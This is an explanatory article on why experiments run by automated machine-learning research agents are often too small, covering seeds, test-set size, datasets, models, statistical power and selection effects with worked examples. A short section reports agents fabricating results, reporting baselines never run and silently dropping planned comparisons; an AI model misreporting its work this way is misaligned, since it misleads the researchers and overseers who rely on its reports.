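# Underpowered experiments in automated machine-learning research

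## Automated machine-learning research and the ways an experiment can be too small

Automated machine-learning research is the use of AI systems to carry out machine-learning studies with little or no human help. The system proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiments and often writes a paper about the results. Its central component is a research agent, a language model that plans, runs and reports experiments using tools such as a file editor and a command line. The software and standing instructions that let the model work as an agent are called the scaffold. Machine learning suits automation because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer, so an agent can get from a question to results without anyone setting up equipment.

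A recurring complaint about papers from automated machine-learning research is that their experiments are too small. An agent tests its idea on one dataset with one model, perhaps in a single training run, and then draws a conclusion about machine learning in general. How well the experiment supports that conclusion depends on which part of the experiment was small and how much the agent claims.

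### From idea to paper

Surveys define the field broadly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, include any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This definition covers both programs that only propose hypotheses and programs that produce a finished manuscript. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, divide the work into eight stages, from idea generation through experiments, writing and peer review to posters and slides. A shorter sequence is enough for judging an experiment: idea, plan, code, runs, analysis, paper, review.

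The agent starts by searching the literature and stating a hypothesis. It then chooses datasets, a measure of success, and existing methods (baselines) to compare against. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a pipeline that divides this work among separate agents. One turns an idea into testable hypotheses with named datasets, baselines and metrics, another converts those into a step-by-step implementation plan, and a coding agent then writes and runs the code. After the runs, the system analyses the results and writes a manuscript, which is then reviewed, often by another language model, as in The AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues built (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). The steps do not always run in this order, because a reviewer's objection can lead to more experiments, as Kong and colleagues point out. An early error can also persist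 into the paper.

The plan largely determines an experiment's size, and computing time limits the plan. The number of training runs is the product of the numbers of datasets, models and repeats, so three datasets, three models and five repeats require 45 runs for the new method and another 45 for each baseline. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents written guidelines that advised cutting an over-budget plan to fewer repeats, smaller models or fewer datasets. A small experiment can also be a deliberate pilot study, which only needs to show whether a larger one is worth running. The pipeline in *ScientistTwo* (2026), for example, compares an idea with a reproduced baseline on a subset of the data before running the experiment on the full set.

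Some research agents never write a paper and only try to improve one metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks with a fixed metric, where a program can check the outcome, from open-ended research, where someone has to choose the hypotheses and decide what evidence would settle the question. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a well-known example of the fixed-metric kind. An agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and checks the edits against a fixed metric. Fortune (2026) reported that one such session ran for two days and 700 experiments.

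A loop like this works on one training setup by design, which is fine as long as the claim is only that this setup now trains better. Scope, the range of datasets, models and settings a claim covers, becomes an issue once somebody applies the edits to another model. For a system that writes papers, scope is an issue from the start, because the system writes its own conclusion and sets how general it is.

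### One experiment, step by step

Suppose an agent is testing whether language models learn to sort text better if they train on easy examples before hard ones. It finds a dataset of 5,000 complaints sent to a bank, each labelled with the department that should handle it. It sets aside 200 complaints as test items and some others for choosing settings (the development set), and trains on the rest.

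The model is a small language model with 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the model's size. The agent trains one copy in easy-first order, the new method, and another in random order, the baseline. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of some parameters and the shuffling of the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so running the same training with a different seed repeats the experiment with different random choices.

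The easy-first copy sorts 168 of the 200 test complaints correctly (84%) and the baseline copy 164 (82%). The difference, two percentage points, is the observed effect size.

What the agent would like to know is a little different. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity of interest as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe (the architecture, the training data and everything else the researcher controls in training), a is the change under study, y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E is the average over random variation. The agent has one noisy reading of each of the two terms, for one recipe. It can fall short by measuring τ badly, or by measuring it well for a recipe that differs from the ones its conclusion covers.

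### Too few test items, seeds, datasets or models

First, the test set may be too small. On most of the 200 complaints, the two copies are both right or both wrong, so those complaints don't help separate them. If only the easy-first copy was right on 12 complaints and only the baseline copy on 8, the whole two-point lead comes from that 12–8 split. A fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 12 times about one time in four. With 2,000 test items and the same proportions, the split would be 120–80, and a fair coin tossed 200 times lands heads at least 120 times only about three times in a thousand.

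Having too few test items weakens even the most modest claim, that one trained copy is better than another on complaints of this sort. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as if they were a sample from a much larger unseen population, and *evalci* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call the step from the score on the sample to the expected score on the population a generalization inference. They give three conditions that are together sufficient for it: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The number needed depends on the size of the effect, and two hundred complaints would be enough for a gap of 20 points.

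Suppose the agent now finds a million test complaints and the lead holds up. This establishes that one copy beats the other, but the claim in the agent's paper is about a way of training, and the agent still has only one copy from each. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish a model, which is one particular set of learned weights, from a learning approach, which can produce many different models depending on the random numbers used. The easy-first copy may have had a lucky seed, so using few seeds weakens claims about methods. Someone choosing between two finished models to install at the bank needs no more seeds, because that choice depends only on how those two models perform.

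Giving two methods the same seed does not remove luck from the comparison, because one seed can affect the two methods very differently (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*). Researchers usually address this by training each method several times with different seeds and comparing the two distributions of scores. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classes this as a risky use of seeds when only the seed varies, and recommends tuning the seed like any other setting if the goal is to compare the best models that two architectures can yield. How many seeds are enough therefore depends on whether the claim is about a method's typical run or its best one.

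An experiment can also be too small because it uses only one dataset. If easy-first training wins across 50 seeds and a million test items, all from the same bank, the agent has shown only that it works on that bank's complaints. Perhaps the easy complaints there are short ones about lost cards, and putting those first happens to help. More test items from the same bank cannot expose this, because they share its quirks. Ferrer and colleagues give a medical example. If a hospital records its patients in one room and the healthy volunteers in another, a speech model can learn to recognise the room, and it will do well on any test recordings from the same collection.

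Having too few datasets weakens the claim that the method helps with a task, here text classification. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from the tested datasets to the task extrapolation, and it needs evidence that the result holds on related problems and other data distributions. When an author lacks this evidence, Ferrer and colleagues recommend reporting the gain as one obtained when both methods train on a specified set of data, rather than as a gain in the domain of interest.

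Last, an experiment can test too few models. "Language models learn better from easy examples first" is a claim about a large and varied population, and the agent has tried one member of it. A model with 100 million parameters might need easy examples first, while one a thousand times larger might not. König and colleagues call a small model that stands in for a large one a proxy model, and say its main weakness is external validity, because τ for one recipe may differ from τ for another. They add that settling the matter requires further experiments at a larger scale. Small models provide no evidence about abilities that appear only above a certain size. Testing a range of sizes from one family of models still leaves open whether models with a different architecture or different training data would respond in the same way.

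Having more of one of these does not make up for having too little of another. Doubling the number of seeds, for example, does not help an experiment whose weakness is that it uses a single dataset. In König and colleagues' terms, test items and seeds affect statistical validity (whether the estimate is reliable), while datasets and models affect external validity (whether it applies elsewhere). *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, similarly separates the external validity of claims about a learned model from that of claims about a learning algorithm.

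### Two senses of "underpowered"

Statistical power is the probability that a significance test rejects the hypothesis of no difference when an effect of a given size exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, mention the common convention that an experiment with less than 80% power is underpowered. They illustrate power with two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. A survey of 100 people would reach a significant result more than 80% of the time, and a survey of 25 people only about 30%.

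Power depends on the assumed effect size. A test set of 200 items can be enough to detect a 20-point gap but far too few to detect a one-point gap, so the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the experiment would detect with 80% power, is often more useful.

Low power makes an experiment likely to miss real effects. It also makes the positive findings less trustworthy, which is less obvious. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a paper on preclinical neuroscience, gives the formula for the share of significant results that reflect a true effect:

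PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

R is the odds, before the study, that an effect is real, and α is the test's false-positive rate. Suppose one idea in five works, so that R is 0.25, and α is 0.05. Four in five significant results are then true at 80% power, but only one in two at 20% power, even though the significance threshold is the same.

Audits of agents' papers use "underpowered" more broadly. Zhang and colleagues apply it to a paper with a single small dataset where readers would expect several, one model size where they would expect a range, or one seed for a comparison that involves chance. In this broad sense an experiment is underpowered when it has too few test items, runs, datasets or models for the claim being made. An experiment with 50 seeds and a million test items can have excellent power in the strict sense and still be underpowered in the broad one, if it used one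 dataset and the paper's title is about language models. The reverse happens too: a dozen datasets with 40 test items each look like wide coverage, but each single comparison can detect only a large effect. (One can extend the strict calculation to datasets and models by treating them as samples as well, which requires knowing how much results vary from one to the next.)

Under the broad usage of "underpowered", Zhang and colleagues also flag papers that openly present themselves as pilot or feasibility studies with limited evidence. Such a paper may claim no more than its evidence supports. A rate of "underpowered" papers therefore combines papers that overclaim with papers that are open about their limits, and readers should want to know the proportion of each.

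### Faults of another kind

A narrow experiment can be honest and correctly done. The same papers also have several other faults, and it helps to distinguish these problems because they need different fixes.

The plainest failure is fabrication, where the paper reports numbers that the experiment did not produce or a baseline that the agent never ran. A reader can usually spot a narrow experiment by counting the datasets and seeds in the manuscript, but needs the code, logs and result files to spot fabrication. A related but milder failure occurs when an agent plans a comparison and then leaves it out without saying so.

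Data leakage means that information from the test items reached the model during training or development. In the example, some of the 200 test complaints might be near-copies of training complaints. Leakage violates the condition that the test items be independent of the model. Extra repeats do not help because each one contains the same leak, so their average converges on a wrong value.

A comparison against a weak baseline can be unfair even when the measurement is sound. If the agent spends 40 runs tuning the easy-first method and none tuning the random-order one, a two-point lead may well reappear with every seed and on every dataset, but it would be due to the tuning. An outdated baseline raises a similar problem, because several other methods may beat it too.

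The effect of selecting the best result is harder to separate from the effect of a small experiment. Ding and colleagues list picking a result after the fact from many attempts among the weaknesses that can underlie a machine-written manuscript. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, a bias known as the selection effect, and the bias grows with the noise. An agent that tries 100 ideas on 200 test items and reports the winner will tend to overstate the winner's performance by more than one that tries the same ideas on 20,000 items. The remedy is to test the chosen method on held-out data, which played no part in developing or choosing it. This corrects the inflated score, but it does not broaden the scope of the experiment if the held-out items come from the same bank.

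## What one dataset and one model can establish: the statistics

The agent in the bank example measured a two-point lead for easy-first training. Whether it can generalize from this result to other language models depends on how much the gain varies across datasets, models and seeds. If we know the size of each kind of variation, we can calculate how far off a given experiment is likely to be.

### The variance of an average gain

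Train the new method and the baseline once each, on the same dataset with the same model, and subtract one score from the other. Call this a paired run. Its result is a gain in percentage points, which for dataset j, model k and seed s is

gain(j, k, s) = μ + dataset(j) + model(k) + pair(j, k) + seed(j, k, s)

Here μ is the average gain over all the datasets and models that the claim covers. The dataset term is the difference between the method's average gain on dataset j and μ, and the model term is the same difference for model k. The pair term covers effects specific to a combination of dataset and model. For example, easy-first training might help small models, but only on long texts. The remaining term varies with the seed. Each of these four terms averages zero over the whole population, and their variances are A, B, C and E, in that order.

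Suppose an agent trains every one of K models on every one of J datasets with S seeds each (a fully crossed design) and averages all the gains. If the terms are independent of each other, the variance of that average is

A/J + B/K + C/(JK) + E/(JKS)

Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws of its term. An agent that uses five datasets has drawn five dataset terms, so A is divided by five, however many models and seeds the agent runs on each dataset. Only the seed variance shrinks with the total number of runs. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and μ.

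In an invented example, A = 1, B = 0.25, C = 0.25 and E = 0.36, and the true average gain is 0.5 points. The standard deviation of the gain is then 1 point between datasets, 0.5 between models, 0.5 between combinations and 0.6 between seeds.

The agent can do ten paired runs. If it runs ten seeds on one dataset with one model, the variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.036 = 1.536, and the standard error is about 1.24 points. If it spreads the ten runs over five datasets and two models, with one seed each, the variance is 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.025 + 0.036 = 0.386, and the standard error is about 0.62 points, half as large.

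Neither plan can reliably detect a gain of half a point. A result is conventionally significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and Gelman and Carlin (2014) point out in *Beyond Power Calculations* that 80% power then requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. For a gain of 0.5 points, that means a standard error of about 0.18. The ten-seed plan has roughly 7% power and the spread-out plan 13%. To reach 80% power with one seed per combination of dataset and model, the agent needs about a thousand paired runs, for example 64 datasets with 16 models.

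That number is large because the claim is broad. An agent that makes a narrower claim can ignore some of the terms, as the table shows for the same invented variances. Each row assumes a gain of half a point.

| Claim: the method helps... | Variances that count as error | Paired runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| this model on this dataset | E | 12 (12 seeds) |
| models in general on this dataset | B, C, E | 27 (27 models) |
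| this model on datasets in general | A, C, E | 51 (51 datasets) |
| models in general on datasets in general | A, B, C, E | 1,024 (64 datasets × 16 models) |

These figures apply when the variances are known. An agent has to estimate them from its own runs, which takes more runs. Two models give almost no information about how much models differ.

### Why more seeds cannot repair a single dataset

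With one dataset and one model, the formula reduces to A + B + C + E/S. A single seed gives a standard error of 1.36 in the example. Ten seeds bring it down to 1.24, and infinitely many would bring it to 1.22. Every run on that dataset contains the same dataset term, so averaging the runs leaves it untouched. (A finite test set adds noise of the same stubborn kind, because every seed faces the same test items.)

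Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove the corresponding result for leaderboards that rank models by how well they work as agents. Their formula has the same form, with benchmarks and scaffolds among the sources of variation. If the numbers of benchmarks and scaffolds are fixed, even unlimited test tasks remove only the task-related error. They fitted this statistical model to about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Where there were too few scaffolds, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This projection assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative and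 that a new one takes no work to set up. The second assumption is optimistic for an agent that has to find and clean each dataset itself.

Worse, the agent can't detect the error from its own data. From ten seeds it can calculate how much the gain varies between seeds, and it will report a standard error of about 0.19. That is right for a claim about this model on this dataset, but for the general claim the correct figure is 1.24, more than six times as large. Estimating a variance takes at least two values, so the agent needs at least two datasets to estimate A and at least two models to estimate B. Otherwise it has to borrow the figures from earlier work. For example, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured several sources of variation and found that they affect results markedly.

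Suppose the new method's average effect, μ, is zero. A significance test on the ten seeds should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but as a test of the general claim, it gives one about three-quarters of the time. The test is calculated correctly, and the method really does help or hurt on this particular dataset with this particular model. The agent's mistake is to claim in the title that the result applies to "language models" in general, when it tested only one model on one dataset.

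### Datasets as a sample

Psychologists who study language have faced the same problem. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. Suppose people perform some task, such as typing, equally well on nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests a group of people on a random selection of nouns and verbs and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another experimenter picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results could replicate with any number of new participants, as long as each experimenter keeps the same words. But both general conclusions are false, because each result applies only to the words tested.

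Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A researcher treats a fixed effect as constant across the population of interest, whereas a random effect varies across it. Participants in Coleman's story correspond to seeds, and words correspond to datasets. Treating the dataset as fixed removes A from the formula, which is legitimate if the claim is limited to that dataset.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* uses two possible titles for one brain-imaging study to illustrate the temptation to generalize. One reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, since hardly anyone cares about the word "chair" itself. But they would then have to include the variation between words in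 the error.

In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni extends the complaint from words to stimuli, tasks and research sites in general. He argues that psychologists clearly mean to generalise over all of these but seldom treat them as samples, as they routinely do with the people in their studies. He thinks this inflates the rate of false positives and leads to sweeping verbal conclusions that have little connection to the statistics. Forster and Dickinson used simulations to estimate the inflation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times what it should have been. They also found that the corrected tests Clark recommended were very conservative when the items differed little, which makes real effects easier to miss.

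*Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (2022) criticizes researchers in natural language processing for comparing a few specific systems, often on a single split of the data into training and test sets, and then drawing conclusions about a method's effect across a whole population of systems.

Ball and colleagues showed how large the neglected variation can be, even on a simple task. They asked GPT-4, by then an older OpenAI model, to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of mangos and peaches. On lists of 20 items it was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, which by the usual formula has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they rephrased the question, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra". They call the usual margin a lower bound on the real one because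 it covers only chance variation in which lists were drawn. The result of 48%, give or take 4 points, therefore applies only to that wording and those two words, not to GPT-4's counting in general.

Which terms count as error therefore depends on the claim, so the same data can be excellent for one claim and poor for another. Hardy and colleagues found that the leaderboards ranked complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models, apart from their scaffolds, with reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. A good fit between model and scaffold makes the system better, but it counts as error when the question is which model is better.

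Benchmark datasets are not a random sample, so one could object that A/J has no clear meaning. Nobody has a list of all text classification problems to draw from, and researchers use the datasets they can get. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) observes that availability and computing cost usually determine the number of datasets, and that many studies never report how their datasets were chosen.

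*Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) expects real collections of datasets to violate the assumption of random sampling, but argues that a power calculation can still give a useful order of magnitude for the number of datasets and the error rates. The figure of 64 datasets in the example is only rough, but the gap between one and 64 is too big to be a product of the assumptions. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) makes a similarly rough judgement that comparison studies, which often include up to 10 or 15 datasets, probably use too few given how much performance varies between datasets. Hardy and colleagues instead define their population as benchmarks resembling the ones they have, and accept that nothing follows about real-world uses in general.

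The objection also does little to support a one-dataset paper's general claim. If the sampling model is wrong, the formula's error bar no longer applies, but that gives no new reason to believe the claim. Hand-picking datasets probably makes the error larger than the formula implies, since people tend to pick datasets on which they expect a method to work. Adding more datasets picked in the same way does not remove that bias.

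### Missed, exaggerated and reversed gains

An agent that tests easy-first training on one dataset with one model has 7% power if it uses the correct standard error of 1.24, so it will miss the half-point average gain about 93 times in 100. These false negatives are a well-known problem with small experiments. Gelman and Carlin were more interested in the other seven results, which look like successes.

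"Beyond Power Calculations" (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposes two quantities for statistically significant results. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the probability that the estimate points in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average size of the estimate divided by the size of the true effect. At 80% power, sign errors almost never happen and the average exaggeration is a factor of 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become a problem when it falls below about 10%.

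With a standard error of 1.24, an estimated gain must be at least 2.4 points from zero to count as significant. The true average gain is 0.5, so every significant estimate will be far from the truth. Significant estimates will average about 3 points in size, six times too large. About 13% of them will have the wrong sign, leading the agent to report that a slightly useful method is harmful. Spreading the ten runs over five datasets and two models cuts the exaggeration to a factor of three and the share of wrong signs to about 2%.

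Using the seed-only standard error of 0.19 instead gives the agent high apparent power but many more confident errors. About three in four results are now significant, and roughly 30% of those have the wrong sign for the general claim.

Even a study with a large sample can be underpowered if the effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 points had a standard error of 3.3 points and was statistically significant. Earlier research on sex ratios, however, suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. If the real difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the effect eightfold on average. If it were 0.3 points, the figures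 would be about 40% and 25-fold.

Card and colleagues also warn that in small language-processing comparisons, statistically significant improvements will tend to exaggerate or reverse the true effect. Replication projects in other sciences have found about as much shrinkage as one would expect. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that effects in a large replication of cancer biology experiments were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers, and that effects in a similar psychology project were about half the original size. Journals that prefer striking results would also produce some of this shrinkage, so low power is not the only possible cause.

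The calculation needs a guess at the true effect, and the answer can change a lot with the guess. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools in his own work, because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how forcefully the 2014 paper had recommended the calculations to others. Avoiding significance tests doesn't solve the problem for small experiments, because exaggeration arises whenever somebody filters noisy estimates by size, and significance is only one such filter. An agent that writes a paper only when its method beats the baseline by a good margin applies another. If it published every estimate, the estimates would be right on average, though very imprecise.

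### The best of many variants

An agent usually tries more than one idea. Suppose it tries 100 variants of easy-first training, with different definitions of "easy" and different schedules, and reports the best. If all 100 are equally good, the winner is just the variant with the luckiest noise. If the noise is also independent and normally distributed, the winner's score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above its true level. The figure is about 1.5 for 10 variants and about 3.2 for 1,000, so going from 100 variants to 1,000 inflates the best score less than doubling the noise would.

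In the example, the noise from a single paired run on one dataset has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If none of the 100 variants has any effect, the winner is still expected to show a gain of about 1.5 points, and there is a 92% chance that at least one variant shows a significant improvement at the usual threshold. With ten seeds per variant, the winner's expected gain falls to about half a point, but the experiment takes ten times as many runs.

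Retraining with new seeds exposes this kind of luck, but not the kind that comes from choosing on a single dataset. Suppose the variants are equally good on average over all datasets and models, but each suits some better than others, with the variances from the example. If the agent tries them on one dataset with one model, the dataset, model and pair terms also affect which variant wins. The winner's expected gain is about 3.4 points above the true average. If the agent retrains the winner with a new seed on the same dataset, about 2.8 of those points remain. On a new dataset with a new model, the expected advantage is zero.

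(This assumes that the variants' strengths and weaknesses are unrelated. Variants of one method probably share many of them, in which case the numbers would be smaller, though the pattern would be the same.)

A successful repeat on the original dataset, even if it is run honestly, can provide little evidence about transfer, which is whether a finding holds when the dataset, model or scale changes. The agent selected the variant partly because it suited that dataset, and the variant still suits the dataset when the experiment is repeated.

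### Claims that one case can support

Researchers won't do a thousand paired runs for every idea, and many useful experiments don't need them. The best-known defence of narrow experiments is Mook's 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Mook argues that many psychology experiments criticised for artificial settings and unrepresentative participants were never meant to generalise from the sample to the world. An experiment may instead test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Sometimes the artificial setting makes the finding stronger, as when an effect appears under conditions that should have prevented it.

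This is also a good argument in machine learning. One dataset and one model are enough to establish an existence claim, such as "The order of training examples can change a language model's accuracy by half a point." A single well-measured case in which easy-first training hurts also refutes the claim that it never does. A and B do not enter the calculation in either case, because the claim doesn't involve an average over datasets or models.

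If one case is enough to support a claim, the experiment can use one dataset, but it still needs multiple seeds because seed variance could produce an apparent effect. In the example, it takes about 12 paired runs to show that the effect is real. If the agent found its case by searching through 100 variants, it needs fresh runs to confirm it.

A narrow test can support a broad claim when there is good reason to think that A and B are small. If an agent rewrites training code so that it performs exactly the same calculation with less memory, the saving shouldn't depend on whether the texts are bank complaints or film reviews. But the evidence that A and B are small has to come from outside the experiment, such as from a proof or earlier tests of similar changes on many datasets.

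Pilot studies are useful for choosing which ideas to test further. An agent with 1,000 runs and 100 ideas may well find more by giving each idea five runs and the most promising ones the other 500 than by testing a single idea to the standard in the last row of the table. A pilot is sound if its conclusions are limited to the size of the gain on the dataset and model tested, and whether the idea is worth a larger experiment. The estimated gain is a poor guide to how large that experiment should be. Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary estimates which look interesting are usually biased upwards, so researchers who rely on them plan follow-ups that are too small. Suppose the agent's pilot shows a gain of 3 points, typical of the significant results in the example. A follow-up with five datasets and two models would then seem more than large enough, but it would have only 13% power because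 the true average gain is half a point.

The defence starts to fail when an author goes from claiming that X can cause Y to claiming that it does, or by how much. *Unjustified generalization* makes this point about social psychology, where many experiments are existence proofs. They show that X can cause Y under tightly controlled conditions, but they were not designed to measure how much of Y in the real world is due to X. The paper's example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. The effect appears to shrink as the studies more closely resemble real high-stakes tests. Existence proofs are still worthwhile when the interesting question is whether an effect can occur, but they can't explain an actual gap in test scores.

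Counterexamples have a similar limit. One loss refutes "always helps", but it is weak evidence against "usually helps" or "helps on average", which is what most people who propose a method mean. In the example, the method has a positive average gain but actually hurts on about one dataset–model pair in three. An agent that happens to test one of these pairs could measure the harm perfectly and still be wrong to conclude that the method doesn't work.

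The defence is weakest for conclusions that "nothing works". One case can show that something is possible, but an agent needs evidence about all the cases it didn't try to show that it is impossible, or even rare. A non-significant result is evidence of no effect only if the experiment was precise enough to have found one. The ten-seed plan has a standard error of 1.24 points, so a measured average gain of zero is compatible with a true average gain anywhere between -2.4 and +2.4 points. With 64 datasets and 16 models, the range is about 0.35 points either way, so a measured gain of zero would rule out a true gain of half a point.

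An agent that tries several ideas can still miss every real improvement. Suppose it tests ten methods on the bank's complaints, with a single paired run for each, and each method gives a real gain of half a point on that dataset with that model. The chance that none of them reaches significance is still about one in four, and the agent would then have ten negative results that seem to agree with each other. Negative results may also share a cause unrelated to the methods, such as poorly chosen settings or a bug in the training code.

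An agent in this position can still usefully report the largest gain that its runs rule out for each of the ten methods, along with the dataset, model and settings it used. After 12 paired runs per method, an estimated gain of zero would rule out gains above about a third of a point on that dataset with that model. After one paired run, the same estimate would rule out only gains above 1.2 points.

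## Experiments on how machine-learning results change with seed, dataset and model

An agent that tests one dataset with one model can't measure how much results vary across datasets and models, so it has to rely on estimates from other studies. Several groups have measured this variation by rerunning human-designed comparisons with one condition changed. The most careful studies of seeds and datasets date from 2017 to 2021 and used models that are now outdated. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

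### Seeds, data splits and test-set size

Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of random variation within a dataset separately, using five tasks: classifying small photographs, marking the objects in larger ones, two language tasks with BERT (a language model from 2018), and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they retrained the model 200 times, varying only that source.

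The random division of the data into training and test items caused the most variance. The starting values of the parameters generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples caused about as much as the starting values. Researchers often choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) with an automated search that involves chance. Repeating that search added about as much variance as changing the starting values.

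The split affected results mostly because the test set was limited in size. On the three classification tasks, a binomial calculation from the number of test items predicted the spread well. This is the same noise as in the 200 bank complaints, not variance between datasets.

At the time, researchers usually repeated an experiment by changing only the model's initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues found that 100 such runs were, at best, as informative as two complete repeats that varied everything, including the hyperparameter search. When they varied everything except that search, 100 runs were as informative as 2 to 100 complete repeats, depending on the task, and took about a fiftieth of the compute needed for 100 complete repeats. An agent that already plans ten runs can therefore learn more from them, without using more compute, by splitting the data into training and test sets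 differently each time.

They also used the measured variances to simulate comparisons between two methods. Comparing a single run of each gave a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements that mattered, meaning those where the new method would win at least three paired runs in four. Averaging 50 runs reduced false alarms to under 5% but missed about 90% of the improvements, because the new method still counted as better only if its lead was as large as a typical published one. Counting how often the new method won its paired runs worked better, with about 5% false alarms and 30% misses.

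Card and colleagues asked in 2020 whether standard test sets were large enough to detect the gains researchers claimed on them. For tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing system that could be detected with 80% power. The table compares this estimate with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record, both in percentage points.

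| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was much smaller than the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements they collected came from adequately powered comparisons. They also estimated that a typical machine-translation test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a gain of one point in BLEU, a standard translation score. All these figures are for comparisons between two trained models, not between methods.

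Seeds were a more notorious problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and some splits, such as the five best against the five worst, would look different in almost any experiment. The result therefore shows that five runs can mislead badly, but not how often they do.

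*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on a benchmark of 26 Atari video games, then drew smaller random sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have found. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, became stable only with 50 to 100 runs. Even a 25% improvement over a rival algorithm took about 25 runs to detect. Averaging the middle half of the scores instead of taking the median gave much more precise results from the same runs.

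Part of the confusion came from how scores were selected rather than from too few runs. The evaluation of the CURL algorithm used the maximum score instead of the score at the end of training, and CURL appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

They also checked published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 games, by estimating the probability that a run of the "improved" algorithm would beat a run of its predecessor on a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50–70% for several claims and 40–50% for one. Many of the improvements were therefore unreliable from game to game and run to run, but they may still have been real, since a probability of 60% is compatible with a modest advantage.

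### Seed noise in recent language models

Recent measurements suggest that seed noise is modest in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Either source alone produced nearly the whole spread, whereas two independent sources of these sizes would together produce about 0.0105. This suggests that any small disturbance is enough to change the course of training.

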